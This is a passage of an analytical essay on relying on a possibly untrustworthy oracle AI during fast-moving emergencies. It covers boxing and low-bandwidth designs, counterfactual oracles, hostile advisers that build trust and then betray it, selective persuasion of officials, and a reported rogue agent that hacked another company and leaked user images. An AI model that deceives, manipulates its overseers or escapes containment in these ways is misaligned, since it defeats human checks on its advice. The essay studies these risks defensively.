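Often the evidence belongs to several organisations. RAND's participants noted that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* reports that OpenAI realised the agent in the Hugging Face attack was its own only after the victim had published a blog post about it. When METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the attack, it relied on OpenAI's staff to collect data and answer questions.

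Some evidence may not exist. *The Tireless Threat*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images on public websites, and that the company could not tell whose they were because its systems could not link them to accounts. An oracle might recognise a face or a street in some of the pictures, but it could not recover a link that no system had kept. If the company had kept records of the link, it could have identified the users, but everyone who uploads an image would have lost some privacy.

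An oracle could still save investigators a lot of time by telling them which server to seize first and which company's logs would best separate the remaining suspects. It could also identify measures that make sense whoever is guilty. RAND's participants called these "no-regret" responses and gave examples such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Officials could start on these before investigators reached the server.

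## Checking an answer before acting on it

Somebody has to decide whether to rely on the oracle's answer. The hospitals in the earlier example spent one of their ten days on that decision. Their oracle is honest and very capable, so the day would usually look wasted in hindsight, but the managers can't be sure it is honest, and even an honest oracle can be wrong about a program that appeared yesterday.

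### When a check is worth the delay

A check is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm the threat does in the meantime. Suppose there is a probability p that the oracle's plan is harmful, that following a harmful plan would do damage H, and that the threat has done damage D so far. If damage grows in step with infections, which double every T, a check that takes time t adds D × (2^(t/T) − 1). Checking therefore pays if

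**p × H > D × (2^(t/T) − 1)**

Suppose 100 hospital machines are infected, the number doubles daily, and a faulty fix would disable 20,000 machines. Checking the fix for a day allows another 100 infections, so the check is worthwhile if the chance of a faulty fix is above 0.5%. A three-day check allows 700 more infections and is worthwhile only if that chance is above 3.5%. An hour's check allows about three more, so it is worthwhile even if only one fix in 6,000 is faulty. If the infection spread as fast as the Slammer worm, a 30-second check would allow about 1,050 more infections, and nobody can review a fix in 30 seconds.

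The formula assumes that the check catches every harmful plan and that defenders can still stop the threat afterwards. In this example, a three-day check would be too slow, because 800 machines would be infected by then and the crews lose control at about 720.

### Answers that are hard to find but quick to check

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works. Mathematical proofs are often like this, and so are some answers defenders would need in an emergency. If the oracle supplies a command that makes a malicious program delete itself, engineers can try it on an isolated infected machine and see the result within minutes.

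A software patch takes longer to check. Engineers can attack a patched machine with the original program and run their usual tests, perhaps in an hour. The tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, so a patch might pass them all and still crash an infusion pump a week later. Installing it on ten machines first would reveal some of these faults but add more delay.

Most of the time needed to check an untested drug is spent waiting for the human body to respond. Laboratory tests can show fairly quickly whether the drug kills the pathogen in a dish, but doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover, and regulators will want evidence from trials. An oracle could design a better trial, but that wouldn't make patients recover sooner. A strategy such as closing the ports may be even harder to check, because officials can't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.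 They can check the facts and calculations behind the advice, but they still have to judge whether it is wise.

People can keep checks short by asking the oracle only questions they could eventually answer themselves. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes an earlier proposal by Yampolskiy to limit an AI to such "safe questions". A researcher with two possible cancer cures might ask which to pursue first. In an outbreak, doctors could ask the oracle to rank ten existing drugs and then test them in that order. A bad ranking would waste time, but it wouldn't put an untested drug into general use. But the restriction also rules out the questions for which people would most need a superintelligence.

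Officials could also speed up a check by publishing the oracle's plan so that thousands of experts could look for mistakes at once, but the attacker could read it too. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, illustrate the problem with a treasure hidden in one of two places. A defender and an attacker each search one. Whoever finds the treasure alone scores 1 and the other scores 0, and if they search the same place they score 1/2 each. Without advice, each averages 1/2. If an adviser tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages 3/4. If the adviser announces the location, both players go there and she scores 1/2 again.

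They also prove a more general result for a large class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If public advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also lets an attacker with at least her computing ability work out his. This matters most against opponents who can change their plans, such as human hackers or a rogue AI. Publishing is safer in a natural outbreak because a virus can't use the advice. In a cyberattack, officials may have to rely on a few trusted reviewers and accept a slower or less thorough check.

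### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky explored an extreme case of a checkable answer in a dialogue between Alice, who thinks a machine that only answers questions must be fairly safe, and Bob, who keeps finding flaws in her designs.

Alice first seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob replies that something much cleverer than people might use radio waves in ways people haven't imagined. She puts the machine inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice decides not to tell it that humans exist, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing, so that the delay before an answer can't carry a hidden message. She wants to use those bits to ask which of two policies would better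 protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob asks how she could trust the choice, since a hostile machine could use even one bit to steer the future toward its own goals.

In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the machine looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for almost all ordinary mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this would work but says it is now useless. It might settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, has a proof, but this wouldn't save the world. AI safety researchers rarely have an exact theorem whose proof would solve their problem, because most of their work is deciding what to prove. When Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems,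 Bob objects that this would again give it many ways to influence people.

Bob is too pessimistic about computer security, where engineers can express some useful properties as theorems, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. A year before an attack, Alice's machine could confirm this property for the hospitals' software, and nobody would have to trust the machine's motives. It would help much less during the attack, when engineers would need a patch and the machine could only output a 1 or a 0.

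If the oracle could output a patch together with a proof, the hospitals could use a program to check the proof quickly before installing the patch. But the proof would cover only the property that engineers had written down. A patch proven to block the attack might also switch off the ventilators if nobody had required that they keep running. Proofs also wouldn't help with advice such as closing the ports, because nobody knows how to write "closing the ports is wise" as a theorem.

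### Forecasts made as if nobody will read them

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to keep more of an oracle's usefulness. Both should be safe even if the oracle would give any answer that let it escape.

The counterfactual oracle deals with predictions that change what they predict. If an oracle forecasts a million infections, people may stay at home and prove it wrong. A forecast of a medicine shortage may cause one by sending people rushing to the pharmacies. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy could therefore encourage it to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

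The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each question, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. Its reward is

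**R = I × S(F, o)**

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the true value, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which on average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The oracle doesn't know beforehand whether an erasure will happen, so its best policy is to answer as if one will. It gains nothing from manipulating readers, because it never earns a reward when there are any.

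Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. As intended, training reduced the error to zero in the hidden forecasts but not in the public ones. An oracle optimized for accurate public forecasts would forecast 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and the forecast itself would raise the profit to that level.

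In an outbreak, this design suits questions such as how many people will be in hospital on Friday if nobody reads the answer. Officials could use the forecast as a baseline when deciding whether to close schools. People who hadn't read it would still react to the news and to sick neighbours, so the forecast only approximates what would happen if no one reacted.

The design has drawbacks in an emergency. If an answer is erased, officials get no answer, and they must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle would have to account for people reading the second one's answer, and its forecast would no longer describe a world without oracles. Making erasures rare reduces the risk of officials getting no answer, but it also slows learning, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. With one erasure per hundred questions, it would need about a hundred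 questions to get feedback once, so most of its training would have to happen before the outbreak.

Questions about remedies are harder to handle because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke explain, asking whether a treatment will work gives useful information only if people would really test the treatment if the oracle's answer were erased. Doctors would have to commit to a trial before seeing that answer. The design could save officials the time they would spend asking whether the oracle is manipulating them, but it doesn't protect them against honest mistakes, so they would still need to check the oracle's data.

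### Picking from a list of plans

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe. The list might be contingency plans that a government approved before the emergency. With 32 plans, the oracle's answer is a number from 1 to 32, which takes five bits. Experts can spend months checking the plans in advance, so during the emergency they only have to judge whether the oracle has picked a suitable one. The worst the oracle can do is pick the most harmful plan on the list, which could still be bad if one of the plans is to shut down the power grid.

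A longer list of plans would cover more emergencies, but choosing from it would take more bits. Suppose people think five bits is the longest safe message and want to choose among 1,024 plans, which takes ten. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two halves that are harmless separately might form a dangerous message together. People would have to verify the first half before asking for the second. This could work if the first answer named one of 32 kinds of malware, which a laboratory could confirm, and the second named one of 32 responses. But if the laboratory needed a day, a threat that doubles daily would double before people could ask for the second answer.

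People read this oracle's answers, so its predictions can again change what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. "Which hospital will the hackers attack next?" fails this test. Staff would protect the hospital it named, the hackers might attack another, and the oracle would lose its reward even though its warning was useful.

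"Which plan would work best?" is a better question, but the answer is harder to score because nobody sees how the other plans would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar problem with research projects, and suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a random one and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. A government is very unlikely to give one region a randomly chosen plan during an epidemic, but it could make such comparisons in drills.

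### Advisers of unknown loyalty

If people don't want to restrict the answers this much, they could try to find out whether the oracle is trustworthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey mentions mixing real questions with test questions whose answers people already know. A good record on the test questions would be decent evidence of competence but weaker evidence of loyalty.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study advice from an oracle that may be hostile. A player receives advice from an oracle that is far better at chess than either player. Chance decides whether the oracle is friendly and tries to help the player win, or is hostile and tries to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which oracle is giving the advice. Researchers could vary the odds, the skill gap and the length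 of the messages to see when players do better by following the advice.

Two of their smaller examples show why an oracle's loyalty is hard to prove. In one, a player opens two of many doors, getting the oracle's advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small one, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle can prove itself by naming the great prize first, because a hostile one would never give that away. In the other, there is also a trap behind one door, which does far more harm than the great prize does good, but only if the player opens that door second. A hostile oracle would now give away the great prize so that the player trusts its second recommendation. Years of excellent advice on ordinary outbreaks might therefore not show that it is safe to follow an oracle when it recommends shutting down a country's power grid.

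It can still be reasonable to trust an oracle when the situation is desperate. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no other information, following the oracle is better than guessing if the oracle has more than a one-in-ten chance of being friendly. Miller and colleagues expect a chess player in a nearly hopeless position to take advice even from an oracle that is probably hostile. A government whose own plans have all failed might reasonably do the same, unless bad advice could make things much worse.

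Doubt also affects what a friendly oracle should say. Very strong chess moves can look bizarre to people, and Miller and colleagues point out that the oracle may therefore need to suggest moves that look strong as well as being strong. In an emergency, this could mean recommending the second-best plan because officials can understand it in an hour.

Three years later, people played the role of oracles in small experiments. *Deception Chess* describes a 2023 game in which a player named Alex had three stronger players as advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex beat his computer opponent, even though he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging moves, which he found much easier than thinking of good ones himself. This is encouraging, because defenders who can check a plan don't need to know whether its author is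 loyal. But the skill gap was small, and the computer played so badly that the liar Alex trusted never got a proper chance to betray him.

In a second game, three much better players advised a beginner, and again one was honest and two lied. The honest adviser struggled to explain his reasoning more than a move or two ahead. Late in the game, with time running out, he warned that a capture would be a terrible blunder. The beginner made the capture immediately and lost. Zane never organised a third game, and two games prove very little, but the second illustrates how a correct warning can fail under time pressure.

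More recent experiments use language models as the advisers. In one game from *The Point of No Return* (2026), an adviser paid on commission recommends a financial product, and the investor either follows the recommendation or audits it and follows a second opinion. A hospital could also get a second opinion, but the infection would spread while it waited.

### When people stop checking

Besides spending too long checking an answer, people might check it too little. In a passage headed "Oracles will become authorities", Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that people with the final say might lack the time, motivation, knowledge or confidence to verify an oracle's advice. Their example was APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors. Earlier writers had feared that as doctors came to trust it, they would routinely act on its recommendations and find them difficult to challenge, until the system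 in effect made the clinical decisions.

That was only a prediction about APACHE, but the incentives behind it are plausible. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that officials often follow procedures strictly so that nobody can blame them for mistakes, and following a superintelligence would be an even better excuse. An official may lose her job if she overrules the oracle and turns out to be wrong, but if she follows bad advice, she can blame the oracle. Speed adds to the pressure, since some missile defence systems give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

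If the oracle is honest and nearly always right, this habit would save time and do little harm. The hospitals could replace their day of checking with a signature, but they would have little protection against the oracle's rare mistakes and would still have to wait for the signature.

Software development offers some evidence of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human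 reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

After human review declined, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One might have expected more reversals if human review had been catching many serious faults. Perhaps much of the lost review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers had caught the same faults. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss some defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied ordinary work at one company, whereas a fault in an emergency patch could shut down every hospital that installs it before anyone has time to reverse it.

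The 24 developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the extra volume could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, but also that AI reviewers improved quality and speed and helped them decide where to look. A second AI could likewise direct a duty officer to the few risky lines in the oracle's patch. It would be most useful if a different team had built it from different data, since a copy of the oracle would probably make the same mistakes.

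He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Hospitals could install patches on office computers once the patches pass automated tests, and reserve their engineers' time for changes that affect ventilators.

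## Deciding and coordinating once the advice is in hand

Suppose the hospitals' managers have checked the oracle's plan and all believe it. Their timetable still allows a day to approve it and another for the hospitals and their suppliers to agree who does what. Better advice may not shorten either step much. A director can accept that the plan will work and still hesitate to cancel a week of operations, and a supplier may want to know who is paying before it sends its engineers.

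### Correct warnings that leaders dismissed

Governments have sometimes ignored advisers who were right. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the major failures of warning came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts missing relevant data. He doubted that reorganising the intelligence agencies would help much, because the evidence would still be ambiguous, leaders would still be short of time, and most of the proposed reforms would create new problems.

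Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, applied this argument to two American failures. On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in South Vietnam. Intelligence reports had mentioned many of the targets, but American leaders had dismissed the possibility of an all-out offensive. They were also busy with North Korea's seizure of the US intelligence ship *Pueblo* a week earlier. In Iran, violent protests against the Shah began in 1977, but senior officials in Washington paid little attention until October 1978, by which time an orderly transition was nearly impossible. They had based their policy on the assumption that the Shah would survive, so they hadn't asked whether he would.

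The analysts made mistakes too. They did not foresee the scale of the Tet attacks or their concentration on cities. American diplomats in Iran had no direct contact with religious leaders until March 1978, and the intelligence agencies disagreed so much about the Shah's position that they never finished a joint estimate. The two cases therefore support Betts only in part. Better analysis would have helped in both, though the people who received it might still have been preoccupied with other matters.

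An oracle could supply better analysis and fit it on one page. Brevity would matter. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work. The oracle could also tell a president which of two crises will do more damage within days.

Some of the disbelief that Betts attributed to psychology may also have been reasonable. As with alarms from monitoring software, most warnings of a rare disaster are false unless the adviser hardly ever raises a false alarm. A minister may therefore have good reason to dismiss her analysts' warnings, but that reason would not apply to a sufficiently accurate oracle.

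A reliable oracle could still lose credibility. If a government mobilises and the enemy calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. Ordinary false alarms can also damage an adviser's credibility. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. According to Betts, the chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility by being wrong in May, so he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October.

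An oracle could partly protect its reputation by giving a probability for each option, such as a 70% chance of attack if the army stays at home and 10% if it mobilises. If the army then mobilised and no attack came, that would fit the forecast. But if the government always mobilises, nobody finds out whether the 70% was accurate.

The leaders Betts describes had advisers who were often wrong, so his argument is little guide to how they would treat one that was almost always right. A long record of accuracy would probably make officials quick to accept routine advice. They would be slower when the advice concerns something that has never happened, or when accepting it means admitting their own policy has failed.

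### Seventy approvals

A plan that every leader accepts in principle can still stall in the offices that report to them. The classic example is a programme that the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, ran in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that the agency had the money and met little open conflict, yet after several years it had achieved almost nothing. In their book *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky blamed "the complexity of joint action", because the programme needed many people to approve it and then to keep to their agreements.

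They explained the difficulty with a short calculation. If a plan needs n separate approvals, and each approver independently agrees with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is

**P = pⁿ**

| Chance that each approver agrees | Success with 10 approvals | Success with 70 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

A plan that needs 70 approvals will almost certainly fail, even if each person is 95% likely to support it. An oracle could improve the odds by giving each approver a clearer case. If that raised each person's chance of agreeing from 95% to 99%, the plan's chance of success would rise from 3% to about one half. The oracle could also search the relevant laws for a route that needs only ten approvals, which would raise the plan's chance from 3% to 60% even if each person's chance of agreeing stayed at 95%.

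The usual objection is that real approvers do not decide independently. If sixty-nine officials follow the health minister, the plan's chance of full approval is close to the minister's 95% chance of agreeing. A refusal is also seldom final. If each official who refuses is asked once more, and is again 95% likely to agree, the chance of full approval rises from 3% to 84%. Supporters can also drop the parts of the plan that a reluctant official dislikes, or combine several approvals into one.

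*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out plans. That criticism is fair, and nobody should read the 3% as a forecast, but the calculation is still a useful warning against assuming that near-universal support is enough.

Persistence takes time, which the formula leaves out and which matters in an emergency. Suppose each of the seventy approvers takes an hour. If they act one after another, the plan is delayed by 70 hours, and a threat that doubles daily grows more than sevenfold. If they all start at once, the delay is only as long as the slowest approval. If approval times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the slowest would take just under five hours on average, and the threat would grow by about 15%. An oracle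 could work out which approvals depend on one another and send out the rest together. Governments can save more time by granting approvals before the emergency.

### One holdout or one defender

The number of people who must agree depends partly on the kind of defence. Economists describe this with two rules from Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Let xᵢ be the effort that each participant i puts in and X the protection that everyone receives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the protection:

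**X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)**

Under the best-shot rule, the largest effort does:

**X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)**

A dike around an island is a weakest-link defence, because the sea comes in at the lowest section however high the neighbours build theirs. Designing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot defence, because one laboratory can find and publish a design even if the others fail. But one laboratory cannot manufacture and distribute the vaccine for the whole world.

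Whether a defence needs every country or just one to succeed can matter more than how reliable each country is. Suppose twenty countries face a threat and act independently. If all of them must take part and each is 95% likely to do so, the defence succeeds 36% of the time. If any one of them can stop the threat alone and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the defence succeeds 88% of the time.

A holdout matters most when the threat copies itself. Suppose rogue copies of an AI are spread evenly over the twenty countries, and nineteen countries remove all of theirs. The remaining 5% need only 4.3 doublings to get back to the original number. At one doubling per day, the nineteen countries gain less than five days, unless they can keep the copies from coming back. A hospital that leaves its machines infected after all the others have cleaned theirs creates the same problem.

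Most real cases are less extreme. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes "weaker-link" goods, such as the control of computer viruses, for which the smallest contribution has the greatest effect but the others still count. Countries can also cut a holdout's network connections or close their borders to its travellers. This turns one large defence into several smaller ones, but it hurts people in the holdout country who had no say in the decision, and it fails if the threat has another way out.

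An oracle may be most useful here if it can find a remedy that doesn't need everyone's cooperation. Removing malware machine by machine requires every owner's help, while the self-deleting command from the earlier example requires only one engineer who can send it, provided it reaches every infected machine. Nobody would have to persuade all twenty countries to act. But one government could also release a bad remedy without asking the other nineteen.

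### Bargains, verification and shared forecasts

If a threat does need everyone's help, governments may hold back simply because they expect others to. Suppose that closing its networks costs a country 1 unit and brings it 3 units of benefit, but only if every other country closes its networks too. With one partner, who will cooperate with probability q, closing is worthwhile if

**3q − 1 > 0**

or in other words if q is greater than one third. With nineteen partners who decide independently, the condition becomes 3q¹⁹ > 1, and q must be above 94%. All twenty countries can want the same outcome and still do nothing, because each has a small doubt about each of the others.

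A shared forecast can reduce those doubts. If all twenty governments ask the oracle what will happen without a joint closure, and each knows the others have read the same answer, they have less reason to suspect that one of them underestimates the danger. This would help a great deal if the doubts came from ignorance, but the governments would still have to agree on who should pay.

The oracle could help with that too. Suppose closing costs one country 4 units instead of 1, perhaps because its economy depends on online services. It would lose 1 unit overall even if everyone else cooperated, so it refuses. The other nineteen would each gain 2 units. If each gives the reluctant country 0.1, it receives 1.9 in total and comes out 0.9 ahead, while the others still gain 1.9 each. Negotiators might take weeks to find such a bargain among hundreds of conflicting demands, but an oracle could propose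 it in the first minute.

But once countries learn that high costs earn compensation, they have a reason to claim high costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse weakest-link defences in which each participant alone knows its costs. They find that several outcomes are stable, even when the participants start from identical positions, and that the best of these is still inefficient. An oracle could help governments settle on the best outcome, and it could estimate costs from trade figures and satellite images. It would have more trouble estimating political costs, such as the risk that a prime minister loses her coalition. A bargain may also be impossible, for example if one government expects the threat to ruin its rival and wants that more than anything the others can offer.

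Governments also need to know that the others have kept their promises. An oracle could design checks that people understand and can carry out themselves. Suppose a country promises to switch off a set of machines but secretly leaves 5% of them running. Inspectors who check 100 machines at random have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that is still on. That calculation is easy to verify, but getting inspectors into the data centres is much harder, and a country that leaves the running machines off the list it gives inspectors will pass.

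### Advice from a rival's machine

All of this assumes that the governments accept the same oracle. If an American company owns it, China's leaders will see its advice as American advice. Suppose it advises them to shut down their largest data centres for a week. An honest oracle would recommend this if the data centres were full of rogue AI, but one working for American interests might recommend it even if they weren't, so the recommendation alone does little to help Beijing tell which kind of oracle it is dealing with.

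This suspicion exists even without an oracle. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which American officials raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the subject as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so distrust slowed agreement but did not prevent it.

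China could check the advice with an oracle of its own. If two oracles built separately gave the same answer, both governments would have good reason to believe it. But this only works if the second oracle is nearly as capable as the first. Otherwise the country with the weaker one must either trust its rival's oracle or rely on advice it knows to be worse. The leading country may also refuse to share an oracle that gives it an advantage. The two countries could build one together, but they would need to start years before the emergency and give each other access to work that both now treat as secret.

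The US-China arrangements are much more modest. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which nearly match, though the American one uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House gave no starting date. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

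The details that would determine how fast a warning travels are still missing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the channel.

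In mid-November the channel was still not operating. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two countries were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

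So at least 52 days passed between the announcement and the last report that the channel was not yet working. There was no emergency at the time, and in one, officials would surely call each other sooner, but they would have to improvise. Suppose AI agents that have escaped from an American laboratory break into the Chinese power grid, and an American oracle identifies them within a minute. Officials in Washington would still have to convince Beijing that the break-in was an accident. Log files that Chinese engineers could compare with their own would help more than the oracle's conclusion.

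### Persuading people who refuse

An oracle might get past these refusals by being very persuasive, which is no longer far-fetched. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, to compare AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

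In a follow-up, the experts received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments, but they still lost. They tied only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, which suggests that it had been winning largely by supplying more information faster.

That explanation is fairly reassuring if the information is true, since officials should change their minds when they learn more. The experiments also took place in text conversations, and a foreign minister persuaded in one would still answer to a cabinet and an army that had not taken part. The experiments are good evidence that an AI can persuade an individual reader, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade a government.

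*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can also write many candidate replies and choose the most persuasive. An honest oracle could do this without saying anything false. Suppose a minister would approve a shutdown after reading any of 30 accurate briefings, but refuse after reading any of 70 others that are equally accurate. An oracle that can predict her reactions and is pursuing the shutdown will show her one of the 30. Her signature is then no longer an independent check on the plan, because the oracle chose a briefing that it predicted would make her sign. She is still formally in charge, but the oracle decides what happens, which effectively makes it what Bostrom calls a sovereign.

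Good human advisers also choose their words, and few people object when a doctor talks a frightened patient into a necessary operation. The minister may likewise be better off if an aligned oracle persuades her. But she can't be sure the oracle is aligned, and a hostile one would also prepare a briefing for her to sign.

Designers could avoid rewarding the oracle for the effects of its answers, as with the counterfactual oracle and Bengio's Predictor. Operators could also fix the format of a briefing in advance, limit its length, and require the best case against the plan alongside the case for it. Each of these measures makes the minister's approval more meaningful but leaves the oracle less able to change her mind if she refuses for a bad reason.

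An oracle's persuasiveness could also hinder coordination between rivals. A government that believes a foreign oracle can talk anyone into anything has good reason to forbid its officials to read what the oracle writes. The government might still accept a patch, a set of logs or a list of infected addresses, because its own engineers can test these without reading the oracle's argument for them.

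## Cyberattacks that spread faster than people can decide

Engineers can test a patch without trusting whoever wrote it, but they have to install it before the attack reaches their machines. Depending on the attack, they may have less than a second or more than a year.

### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight in New York. It entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated its growth from traffic on the networks they monitored. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded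 networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines stopped working.

Suppose defenders had wanted to save half of the 75,000 machines. Starting from a single infection, the containment window would have been

**8.5 × log₂(37,500) ≈ 129 seconds**

Slammer took longer than the formula implies to reach most of its targets, because its own traffic clogged the networks it used, but the extra minutes didn't help the defenders. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Blocking was also unusually easy, because the traffic was simple to recognise and hardly anything important resembled it. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the filters did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filter started. They saw "no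 conceivable way for system administrators to respond" at this speed.

An alerting oracle might have helped protect one hospital. It could have warned the duty officer after ten seconds, and she could have cut the hospital's connection 50 seconds later, when the worm would have infected only about 130 machines worldwide. After another minute, it would have infected nearly 18,000. She would have needed to be at her desk just after midnight, believe the warning immediately and have the authority to act alone. She would have had no time to check the advice or telephone her director, and she would have protected only her own hospital.

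### How quickly and how widely filters must start

Stopping a worm everywhere requires many network operators to act at once. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly they would have to act against a worm modelled on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in about 14 hours in July 2001. Reaction time in the model includes detecting the worm, alerting all participants in the defence, and switching the defence on.

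The simulations compared two defences. Address blocking cuts off each infected machine, so it needs a new alert for every infection. Content filtering blocks any traffic that matches the worm's code, so one alert covers every copy, as long as the copies look alike. If every machine on the internet took part and received alerts simultaneously, address blocking needed a reaction time under 20 minutes to hold the worm to 1% of its targets, while content filtering could take two hours. An oracle that described the worm's traffic precisely would therefore give operators about six times as long to react as one that only listed infected machines.

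To hold the infection to 10% of the targets, content filtering had to start within 18 minutes for a worm ten times as fast, and within two minutes for one a hundred times as fast. The model's equations imply that the faster worm would double about every eight seconds, so this case is close to Slammer, and the two-minute limit is consistent with the containment window above.

These reaction times assume that everyone takes part. In simulations where only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, they covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as fast as the simulated Code Red still infected at least 18% of its targets through the remaining paths, even if the filters started in under a second. Filtering by these 100 providers nevertheless worked much better than filtering by over 5,000 smaller networks that covered only their own customers' traffic.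 An oracle's instant answer would not close the gaps in coverage, but its advice beforehand could help operators choose where to put filters.

### Attacks that leave time for a decision

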